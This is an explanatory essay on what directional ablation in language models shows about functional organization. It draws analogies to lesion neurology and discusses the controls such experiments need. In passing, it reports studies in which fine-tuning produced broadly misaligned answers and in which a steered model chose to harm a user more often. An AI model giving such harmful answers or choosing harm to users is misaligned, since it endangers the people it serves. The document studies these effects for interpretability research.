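# What directional ablations in language models can and cannot show about functional organization

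## Ablating a direction in a language model and lesioning a brain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In directional ablation, a researcher removes one pattern from the model's internal activity while it runs and compares the output with that of the unaltered model. If the model no longer does something it used to do, that is evidence that the pattern played a part in it. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain damage since the nineteenth century. When a patient loses an ability after a stroke, an autopsy or scan shows where the damage, or lesion, is, and the neurologist concludes that the missing tissue served that ability. Such conclusions have been wrong often enough that brain scientists have developed terms for the ways they fail.

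That vocabulary is useful for studying a language model's organization through ablations. But removing a direction is an unusual kind of damage, and what it can show depends largely on exactly what the researcher removes.

### The residual stream and its directions

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, and then a feed-forward block of many neurons processes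 each token separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so later layers can still use an early result. Rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single number in the list, such as the 417th, to represent anything in particular. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors (arrows of length one) along which the model's activations vary with some property of the text.

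The most common way to estimate a direction is to take a difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts one average from the other. For example, if the residual stream had only three dimensions and the averages were (4, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the difference would be (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

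*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests with a slightly objectionable premise, such as drafting an unkind message. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and did something else, mostly complying, on the other 58. Jalal-Kamali recorded the 8,192 numbers in the residual stream at layer 40 of 80, at the last token before the reply began, and subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first. Two directions fitted this way, each on a different half of the requests, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

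There are other ways to estimate a direction besides difference of means, and their results do not quite agree. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) estimated a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in five ways. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, and the paper interpreted them as noisy approximations of a single direction. The methods differed more in a causal test on another model, Pythia-1.4b, which swapped the value along the direction between favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The swap reversed the model's verdict in 17.4% of cases with the difference-of-means direction, and in 53.5% with a direction trained to change the output. Researchers who estimate "the sentiment direction" by different methods may therefore be removing rather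 different things when they ablate it.

### Taking a direction out

Write h for the residual stream at some layer and token, and r for the direction. The dot product h·r, which one gets by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up, measures how far h extends along r. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

h' = h − (h·r)r

If the activation is h = (5, 0, 2) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·r = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3. The researcher subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the model continues with h' = (3.2, −2.4, 2). The dot product of h' and r is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so nothing remains along r, while everything at right angles to r is unchanged. Removing a direction is different from setting entries in the list to zero, since the second entry here changes from 0 to −2.4. The formula also removes all three units along r, regardless of which layers put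 them there or for what purpose. Setting the component along r to zero is itself a choice. In their swapping test, Tigges and colleagues used the value from another prompt instead.

If the subtraction is applied only once, later layers may undo it. If the next layer adds (0, 2.5, 0), the stream becomes (3.2, 0.1, 2) and its dot product with r is 2, so two of the three units are back. Jalal-Kamali projects the same direction out at all 80 layers for this reason. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) follows the procedure from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on refusal and projects at three points within every layer, so that no layer can write to the direction.

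The argument for ablating the direction at every token is similar, because attention heads can bring in from one position what the researcher has removed at another. Models can store information about sentiment at unexpected tokens, such as commas. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. It lost 36% when they ablated the direction only at the commas.

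Ablating a direction at every layer assumes that a vector fitted at layer 40 means the same thing at layers 5 and 75, and it doesn't show where in the model the direction matters. Some researchers therefore project at only one layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a direction at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) also applies the formula at a single layer. A behaviour may survive single-layer ablation because later layers rebuild the missing component.

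Ablation differs from steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the stream. Adding 2r to the h of the example gives (6.2, 1.6, 2). Steering changes every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes only the component along r and leaves an activation without one unchanged. When Jalal-Kamali added the clarifying-question direction at layer 40, the share of 50 test requests that drew a question rose from 40% to 86% at the strongest positive setting and fell to 0% at the strongest negative one, so the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The strongest added vector had a length of 12, about the median length of the whole activation at that layer (12.1), which puts the model some way from its ordinary state. Ablation tests whether the model relies on the direction when nobody steers it. Ablating the direction cut the number of questions from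 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while ablating a random direction had hardly any effect.

In a third family of experiments, researchers delete components by setting the output of an attention head or a group of neurons to zero or to its average, which removes everything the component contributes, in every direction. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) works at this level, searching for the neurons causally involved in each of 46 tasks and measuring how far the sets overlap. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) instead zeroed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a weight matrix in one layer, then scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Directional ablation leaves every component running and removes only what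 each one writes along r.

### From lesion to function

The inference at issue is that if removing X changes behaviour Y, then X serves Y. Its most famous use dates from 1861, when the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient, Leborgne, who could say only "tan". Leborgne died within days, and the autopsy showed damage in the third frontal convolution, a fold towards the front of the brain. A second patient, Lelong, had only a few words left and also had damage in the frontal region. Both men still understood speech. According to Tremblay and Brambati (2024), in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, Broca was the first to assign speech to that specific part of the brain, and the colleagues who had ignored earlier claims of this sort received his enthusiastically.

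Broca's evidence was weaker than its reception suggested. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, the neurologist Pierre Marie objected in the early twentieth century that Leborgne's left hemisphere had extensive damage, that he had had epilepsy since youth, and that his symptoms had been worsening for 11 years before he died. Almost 150 years after Broca's reports, a reanalysis of the two brains found that both lesions extended beyond the third frontal convolution.

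Other critics objected to the reasoning, which better anatomy would not have fixed. Constantin von Monakow, a neuropathologist, held that a symptom shows a defect caused by a lesion, but not necessarily the loss of a function. A patient may fail to name objects because an intact area no longer receives its normal input, an effect he called diaschisis. Kurt Goldstein took the point further in a 1925 lecture, writing that "symptoms are an organism's responses to specific questions raised by us" (translated by Frisch and Métraux, 2025, in *One hundred years of neuropsychology*). He was referring to clinical tests, in which one reaction is isolated from everything else a patient does and then treated as a building block of the brain.

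Even when the facts are secure, lesion findings support only limited conclusions. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, finding that a lesion of X impairs Y establishes that damage to X is sufficient to impair Y. Damage elsewhere may do the same. Some of Broca's successors overlooked this and assumed that anyone with Broca's aphasia must have damage in Broca's area. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, the symptom shows only that some part of the system for speech is damaged. The psychologist Richard Gregory retold an example of his own in an interview for Web of Stories. Taking a part out of a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't show that the part was a howl suppressor.

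Even a sound inference leaves open what "serves" means. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) distinguish a behavioural function, a psychologist's label such as episodic memory, from an operation-function, the computation that a region performs and that may contribute to many behaviours. Lesions yield behavioural labels, and a much-studied region collects dozens of them. Jalal-Kamali's experiment also leaves the underlying operation unclear. The requests that drew clarifying questions were also the more ambiguous ones. Using activations from a far smaller Llama model, which had never produced the replies in question, a classifier could still sort the two groups with 72% accuracy, against 87% for the large model and 50% for guessing. Jalal-Kamali argues, fairly, that ambiguity alone does not explain the difference in accuracy between the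 two models. But that difference concerns what a classifier can read, and the ablation removed the whole direction, including any information about ambiguity it carried. The model may have asked fewer questions because it had lost a tendency to ask, or because it no longer detected that a request was unclear.

### How the two interventions differ

In most practical respects, a language model is a better experimental subject than a brain. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) lists what a neurologist cannot control. Strokes follow the arteries, so they damage some regions often and others rarely, and the damage crosses functional boundaries. Patients differ in age and other illnesses, and surgical patients have had years of epileptic seizures. Patients are also tested days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganized itself. A researcher with a language model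 chooses exactly which vector to remove, can restore the model by switching the ablation off, and can run the same weights on the same prompt with and without the intervention any number of times. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on the advantages of studying artificial networks, lists first the ability to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as one wants.

Exact arithmetic does not guarantee a clean comparison, though. In the work on capitulation, the model first answers a question, and the ablation changed that answer as well as the later behaviour under study. The study therefore had to restrict its comparisons to questions the model got right both with and without the ablation.

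Animal research comes closer to the model experiment than clinical neurology does. Physiologists can cool a patch of cortex for hours, silence it with a drug, or switch off chosen cells with light for milliseconds. But these techniques all act on tissue at a particular location, and a direction in a model has no location. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found were not sparse but spread over many entries of the residual stream. Neurons that lie close together in a brain also often serve the same function, which is partly why a lesion spares unrelated abilities. A transformer's neurons have no spatial arrangement that affects its computation.

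Unlike a stroke, an ablation also starts from a hypothesis. The experimenter chooses the direction, usually from prompts sorted by the behaviour being studied, and names it before ablating it. Goldstein's complaint about the examiner's questions therefore applies to the lesion as well as the test. If a researcher finds a direction that separates prompts that draw clarifying questions from prompts that don't, and the model asks fewer clarifying questions once it is removed, the result confirms that the model uses something in that direction, but it is weak evidence that the direction's name is right.

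Tests done long after damage and tests done immediately after it can both mislead. Bell and Bultitude report that patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, an area of cortex involved in controlling eye movements, were worse at holding back eye movements, whereas healthy people were better at it after experimenters briefly disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses. Slow reorganization after an injury can hide what a region used to do. A language model with frozen weights cannot reorganize between the ablation and the test, but its later layers receive an input unlike those in training and cannot adjust to it. Roll and colleagues treat their own lesion results as a controlled stress test of the model and do not infer from them what a component normally does. The same caution applies to directional ablation, even though it does much less damage.

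### Three senses of functional organization

A system's functional organization consists of its internal processes, the abilities each one serves, and how they depend on one another. The phrase "these two abilities are separate" can express three different claims about that organization.

Saying that two abilities are separate may mean that they use different parts, such as different neurons or attention heads. Broca's claim was of this type, and so is the question behind the search for neurons across 46 tasks. It may instead mean that the abilities have separate representations, with the information each needs lying along different directions in the residual stream, even if every neuron contributes to both. Or it may mean that they have separate causal pathways, so that one can disrupt the steps from input to output for one ability and leave the other working.

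In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that tasks can be at least partly separable by subspace, a set of directions, even when they are not separable by groups of neurons. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They then looked for a double dissociation, in which each of two ablations mainly harms a different task, and scored its strength. In networks with one common type of neuron, the score was 0.00 when they removed groups of neurons and 0.47 when they removed subspaces identified with a linear transformation.

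For language models, the same work supports a narrower claim, one about representations. Saha and colleagues found one subspace in which sentences with the same grammar lie close together and another in which sentences with the same meaning do. They tested this by retrieving each sentence's nearest neighbours. They did not remove the grammatical subspace and check what the model could still do, though they name this kind of test as a natural next step.

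A model can also represent something without acting on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* broke the stream down into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the chosen direction changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, about a third of the effect of removing the whole direction. Ablating another 16, chosen for both their alignment with the direction and the output's sensitivity to them, changed it on 12.1%, so the behaviour did not depend most on the features that best matched the direction.

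## What the loss of one behaviour shows, and which controls it needs

When Jalal-Kamali removed one direction from Llama-3.3-70B, the number of clarifying questions on 50 test requests fell from 21 to 9. To conclude that the model uses this direction in deciding whether to ask, one has to assume four things:

- The ablation removed what the researcher meant to remove.
- The unaltered model showed the behaviour often enough for a loss to be visible.
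- Other disturbances of similar size do not cause the same loss.
- The model used the direction for this behaviour in particular, and did not merely need it in order to run.

Researchers can easily check whether an ablation has worked by measuring how much of the activation still lies along the direction afterwards. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) estimated a "pain direction" in each of 25 open-weight models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and neutral matters, then removed it in several ways. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write along a single direction, the remaining component was zero at every layer. When they subtracted a separately fitted direction at each layer, the component fell by only about 40%, because the vector they removed no longer matched the one they measured.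 If a behaviour survives this weaker ablation, the remaining 60% may be the reason.

Jalal-Kamali's requests also met the condition about the unaltered model. That model responded to nearly half of them with questions, so the rate could rise or fall. The pain experiment had no such baseline, which limits what its results can show.

An ablation can remove more than the researcher intended, even if the model still produces good text. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) projected a small set of directions associated with a reckless speaker out of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout such training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. But the model also failed to learn the narrow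 bad advice. Because the directions were needed for that learning, the result does not isolate what makes the harmful behaviour spread to unrelated questions.

### Necessary for what?

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour disappears without it), and steering tests whether it is sufficient (adding it produces the behaviour). By a strict standard, Jalal-Kamali's direction is not necessary, since the model still responded to some requests with questions after the ablation. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour. Neither test shows the direction's function, meaning what it contributes to the computation.

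The best-known demonstration of that gap is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). It used an exact simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari games console, and treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the processor's behaviours. Jonas and Kording deleted each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Of the remaining 385, some stopped only one game when deleted and the rest stopped two.

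The transistors whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* have no special role in that game. Engineers know that they belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program may use. One game happens to need a given circuit to start and the others do not, so a different set of games would probably produce a different map. Someone could still wrongly conclude from this experiment that the transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*, even though it is excellent by the usual standards of lesion research. It covers every part, nothing else in the chip changes, and the two surviving games show that the processor still runs.

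Jonas and Kording suggest that the deletions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, since a whole game uses too many. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by writing prompts that differ in one respect and need only a one-word answer. Asking a clarifying question is more like playing a game, since it takes several steps, and a direction involved in any of them could be necessary for the model to ask the question.

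Sometimes the obvious label is right. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with a faulty display and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. The paper accepts that the card is necessary for the display, but questions whether anyone now understands how the computer works. Deletion results alone cannot distinguish a video card from a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

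### What to put in the removed component's place

The standard formula leaves nothing along the direction r. More generally, the researcher replaces the component h·r with some value a:

h' = h − (h·r)r + a r

Setting a = 0 gives ordinary directional ablation, but whether zero is a neutral value depends on the model. The example direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) came from two groups of prompts with average activations (4, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1), whose components along r are 5.6 and 0.6. Zero lies just beyond the second group's average. If the model asked clarifying questions in response to the first group but not the second, ablation would make every request look like one that needs no question. Questions would become rarer because the model had received misleading information, not because it had received none. With a = 3.1, halfway between the two averages, the component no longer shows which group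 a prompt belongs to and favours neither. Whether ablation was misleading in this way in Jalal-Kamali's experiment depends on where the averages of its two groups lay.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed about the current input. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict the rest of the activation and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want to measure deletion, but they observe the sum of the two, and the balance depends on the replacement value.

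Zero ablation tests what the model does when the component is absent, which makes sense if zero represents absence in the model. Mean ablation sets the component to its average over a dataset to test what the model would do if the prompt were unremarkable in this respect. But when prompts fall into two clusters, the average may be a value that no real prompt produces. Resample ablation uses the component's value from another prompt chosen at random. That value is realistic, but it comes from a different text, so the test shows how the model responds to the wrong information.

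Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a prompt that matches the original in everything except the feature of interest. In Li and Janson's test case, the original prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop, and it stops just before naming the person Mary gives an apple to. GPT-2 small correctly supplies "John". The counterfactual prompt has the same wording with other names. This keeps spoofing low, but every prompt needs a suitable counterfactual, which is hard to define for a behaviour as loosely specified as asking for clarification. The counterfactual also shares much of the original's content, so the replacement value can restore some of the deleted information.

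Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which chooses the constant a that keeps the ablated model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact model. No method that ignores the current input can do less damage, because any such method amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, and the average damage over many constants cannot be smaller than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from another method must therefore be spoofing.

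Li and Janson ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. These figures are for whole components, which write in many directions, and the proportions for a single direction could be quite different. Li and Janson's definition of optimal ablation also covers single directions, so anyone with a direction to test could measure them.

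Optimal ablation can miss a direction's role in a behaviour if every prompt in the test set elicits that behaviour. For example, suppose the model responds to every prompt with a clarifying question because the component along r is high. Optimal ablation will replace that component with a high constant, so the model will still ask and the direction will look unimportant. The method detects information that varies between the inputs in the set, so the test set should include prompts that do not elicit the behaviour.

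### How much a random direction removes

To show that a loss is specific, most papers repeat the ablation with a random direction. This control is weaker than it looks, because the two ablations can differ greatly in size as well as in direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the squared components of an activation along any 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average the squared component along it is 1/4096 of the squared length, and the component is typically about 1/64 of the length. If the activation has length 64, ablating a random direction typically removes a component of about 1. If the component along the fitted direction is 16, ablating that direction removes 16 times the length and 256 times the squared length.

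Real activations show the same imbalance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to scores attached to texts and found that it accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the total variance, depending on the representation. Random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, and none of the 500 in any representation accounted for as much as the fitted one.

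Jalal-Kamali's control has this weakness. The paper describes the random direction as having the same norm as the fitted one, but all unit vectors have norm 1, so equal norms don't indicate how much each ablation removed. At layer 40, where activations have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, ablating a random direction would typically remove a component of length about 0.13.

The random ablation altered 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, while the number of questions went from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the behaviour survived a real intervention. That is correct, and it rules out the idea that any change to the text reduces the number of questions. However, the model always chose its most probable next token, so a minute disturbance could change one word and, through it, everything after.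 A very small change to the activations could therefore have altered all 86 replies. The control does not show whether a change as large as the targeted ablation's, but in an irrelevant direction, would also have suppressed questions.

### Controls that resemble the real direction

One improvement is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the same prompts, assigns them to the two groups at random and computes the difference of means again. The resulting direction no longer tracks the behaviour, but it comes from real activations, so it tends to point where they vary most. Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along 96 dimensions and 1 along the other 4,000. Their variance will be about 3.3 along an ordinary random direction and about 71 along a shuffled-label direction. When *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* removed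 a shuffled-label direction, a probe could still predict the scores about as well as before, whereas removing the real direction had made the prediction collapse.

The choice of labels to shuffle determines what the control holds constant. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for two types of aphasia by comparing transcripts of patients with those of healthy speakers. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's leaves it fluent but short on meaning. The two directions had median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90. After shuffling the type labels among the patients, the medians rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, because both directions still separated patients from healthy speakers. The lower similarity with the real labels shows that the two types differ in the model. This shuffle can't test whether aphasia in general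 matters, since the shuffled directions still contain it.

Another control is to ablate a direction from an unrelated or neighbouring contrast, estimated by the same recipe. Tagliabue and colleagues ablated directions for fear and for negative emotion alongside two versions of the pain direction, one from templated sentences and one from freer prose. In one small model, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, removing pain directions sometimes made the model treat hostile messages as jokes. This happened in 6 of 100 conversations after removal of the templated version, 17 after removal of the freer one and 26 after removal of both. It never happened when the model was intact, or after removal of the fear, negative-emotion or random direction. The fear and negative-emotion controls make it unlikely that removing just any emotional direction has this effect, which a random vector alone could not have shown. They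 don't guarantee that the removals were equally large.

The control has to match the size of the disturbance directly. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers removed a vision-language direction from the first eight layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. For each of 20 random directions, they scaled the subtraction so that every token lost a vector of the same length as in the real ablation. Removing the real direction had an effect of 15.22 percentage points on the paper's measure. The effects of removing the random directions averaged −1.88 points, with a standard deviation of 3.56, and none came close to the real effect.

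Subtracting the same amount along a random direction gives much better evidence of specificity, but this control is no longer an ablation. If an activation has 16 units along the real direction and 1 along the random one, the real ablation leaves 0 along the real direction, while subtracting 16 units along the random one leaves −15, perhaps a value that the model never normally produces. This control probably does more incidental damage than the real ablation, so it is a strict test when the real direction still has the larger effect. If the two do equal harm, the comparison is hard to interpret.

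Two changes to an activation can have the same length and still differ in other respects. For each of 72 altered prompts that a model got wrong, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) subtracted the model's activation on the altered prompt from its activation on the clean version. Adding half of that difference corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random vectors of the same length corrected 2.78% and random vectors at right angles to the difference corrected 1.56%. Direction clearly mattered, but as the paper points out, no other vector of the same length brings the activation as close to the clean one. Part of the advantage over other candidate vectors may therefore come from this closeness.

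The number of random directions also limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20, the strongest result a simple ranking can give is first out of 21, or p ≈ 0.048. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited model weights and compared each edit with a random one of the same size. The success rates were 30.82% for its edits and 3.13% for the random ones, but with only one random draw per edit, the paper could not estimate how much random edits vary.

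Variation among random directions can change a conclusion. Tagliabue and colleagues also steered a 32-billion-parameter model with the pain direction and had it choose between two buttons. One would relieve its pain but harm the user or another model, and the other did nothing. On all five versions of the harmful button, the model chose harm more often under the pain direction than under ten random directions pooled together, and some of the p-values were very small. When the team later tested 100 random directions individually, 22 produced at least as many harmful choices as the pain direction across the five versions combined. The small p-values had shown that the pain direction differed from the average random direction, but not that it was unusual among random directions. In four other comparisons, where the button offered no relief, at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain direction.

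### When almost any direction will do

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how controls can overturn an apparently strong result. The researchers disabled attention heads in 11 models until a classifier judged a model's retelling of *Cinderella*, or its instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, to be aphasic. This produced 54 successful lesions. They then removed the matching aphasia direction from each damaged model. If the lesion worked by pushing the model along that direction, removing the direction should undo the impairment.

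Removing each lesion's own direction undid 53 of the 54 lesions and lowered the classifier's average probability for the intended type of aphasia from 0.711 to 0.010. Removing three random directions instead undid 51, 50 and 50 of the lesions and left an average probability of 0.081. For nine lesions found by another search method, the average fell to 0.001 when the lesion's own direction was removed and to 0.244 when random ones were, yet the random removals still worked in 21 of 27 attempts.

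The difference between 0.001 and 0.244 does not establish that a lesion's own direction is special, because the researchers did not record how much each removal took out, and by the arithmetic above a random direction usually takes out less. They did match the sizes in a further test on the 54 lesions, where they tried to undo the supposed damage by adding vectors of equal length, either opposite to the lesion's own direction or in random directions. Reversing the lesion's own direction undid the damage in 95% of trials, and random directions did so in 91%. At the weakest setting, the probability of aphasia was 0.024 with the lesion's own direction and 0.078 with random directions. At the strongest setting, it was 0.020 with both.

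The outcome measure was part of the problem. It counted a lesion as undone once the answer stopped looking like the intended type of aphasia, even if the answer was gibberish. The classifier labelled 52 of the 53 "undone" answers as garbled machine text and none as healthy speech. Random removals did somewhat better, since 34 of the 151 that counted as undoing a lesion gave fluent text that the classifier labelled as healthy speech.

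The researchers also removed the directions from undamaged models. Every answer changed, and 20 of the 54 were no longer fluent. In one model, removing the aphasia direction raised the probability of aphasia in its sandwich instructions from 0.006 to 0.848. The ablation damaged language in general, so its success against the lesions is almost no evidence of how the lesions work.

An ablation can remove any behaviour that is easy to abolish simply by damaging the model. A model that produces gibberish asks no clarifying questions, tells no lies and expresses no opinions. Counting what replaces the lost behaviour is more informative. Ablating a direction that governs asking should turn clarifying questions into ordinary answers, which a researcher can count separately from broken ones.

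### What it means when nothing changes

In 24 of the 25 models that Tagliabue and colleagues tested, removing the pain directions made no noticeable difference. The prompts were 100 conversations in which, for example, a user insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work or accused it of moral failure. The intact models had shown no distress in these conversations. Most of them agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no feelings, and they kept doing so after the removal. As Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, a lesion study needs a behaviour that the lesion could take away, so this result can't show whether models use these directions in such situations. Adding the pain direction made all 25 models express distress, so it can produce the behaviour, but it is still unknown whether models rely on it when nobody adds it.

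A null result is stronger evidence when the researcher has confirmed that the ablation removed the component along the direction, that the intact model often shows the behaviour, and that the same test has detected a change after some other ablation. Even then, it shows only that the behaviour does not depend on this direction alone for the prompts tested. A second direction may carry the same information, or other parts of the model may compensate for the loss within the same run.

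How large an effect the test could have missed also matters. Jalal-Kamali calculated this for comparisons between models, using a test that counts only the items on which two conditions disagree and a strict significance threshold of 0.001. If one model shows a behaviour 30% of the time and another never does, the test has a 1.7% chance of detecting the difference with 20 items and a 92% chance with 50. A researcher using this test with 20 prompts would almost always find no significant difference between an ablation that abolished such a behaviour and one that did nothing.

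Showing that an ablation makes no important difference requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a change would matter, say 10 percentage points in either direction, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the common version, with a 5% error rate, the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie within those limits. If the data are weak, the interval is too wide to support a claim of equivalence, whereas an ordinary significance test would fail to reject its starting assumption of no difference.

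In the first half of the data for Jalal-Kamali's random control, for example, the model stopped asking a question on three requests and started asking one on another, a net fall of 4 points. A rough 90% interval runs from a rise of 2.5 points to a fall of 10.5, slightly past the 10-point limit. Over both halves, the net fall is 2 points in 100 requests, with an interval from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 5. The paper's statement that the random direction "changes nothing" is too strong, but the data do support a change of less than 10 points, compared with a fall of 30 points for the fitted direction. This conclusion applies only to the two random directions that Jalal-Kamali drew, one in each half.

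The same reasoning applies to claims that an intervention left another ability intact. Tagliabue and colleagues report that steering with the pain direction did not affect the 32-billion-parameter model's factual accuracy. The model answered 138 of 200 questions correctly with steering and 137 without. If the answers are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +8 percentage points. Showing that the difference is within 2 points would take about 2,900 answers in each condition, even if the two scores were equal.

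## Double dissociation and the arguments about it

A dissociation occurs when an ablation impairs one ability and spares another. This does not by itself show that the two abilities are separate, because the impaired one may need more of something that both use. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Walking also depends on the knee but puts less strain on it.

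The same thing could happen in a language model. If an ablation makes a model slightly worse at keeping track of earlier text, its long proofs may fail while its one-line answers stay correct, although both rely on the same information. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who examined the problem in detail in a 1988 book, called such a result a resource artefact.

### Teuber's remedy

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Hans-Lukas Teuber worried that this might be a "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization" (quoted in Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). The same tissue might serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage. So in 1955 he proposed looking for a second lesion, at another site, that impairs touch and spares sight. He called the two results together a double dissociation.

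Two patients with memory problems show what the second result adds. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that new information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits. The theory could explain this, since he might have lost something that only long-term memory needs. Another patient, KF, who had an injury to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned pairs of words normally. When Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that this was theoretically impossible. Under the theory, such poor short-term memory should have impaired KF's learning too.

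KF's case also shows that a single dissociation can be strong evidence. If a theory implies that the surviving ability needs everything the lost one needs, and more, then a difference in demand cannot explain the result. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, argues more generally that even one dissociation strongly constrains theories if whole classes of them cannot reproduce it.

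### The arithmetic of a shared resource

Shallice worked out which double dissociations rule out a resource artefact. Suppose that two lesions have these effects on two tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Lesion 1 | 40% | 90% |
| Lesion 2 | 85% | 50% |

Suppose that both tasks draw on a single resource and that having less of it never improves either one. Let r₁ and r₂ be the amounts that remain after lesions 1 and 2. Performance on task A is worse after lesion 1 than after lesion 2 (40% against 85%), so r₁ must be smaller than r₂. Performance on task B is better after lesion 1 (90% against 50%), so r₁ must be larger than r₂. These cannot both be true, so no single resource of this kind can explain the table.

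Each step of the argument compares two lesions on the same task, so the tasks don't have to be equally hard, and 50% on one doesn't have to mean the same as 50% on the other.

Damage to a single resource can look like a double dissociation if the two tasks are compared only within each patient. Suppose that tasks A and B both depend on one resource. Performance on A holds up until about half the resource is gone and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. A patient with a mild lesion that leaves 60% of the resource might score 90% on A and 60% on B. A patient with a severe lesion that leaves 40% might score 20% on A and 40% on B. The first patient does better on A than on B, and the second does better on B than on A. But the second patient scores lower than the first on both tasks, because less of the resource is left.

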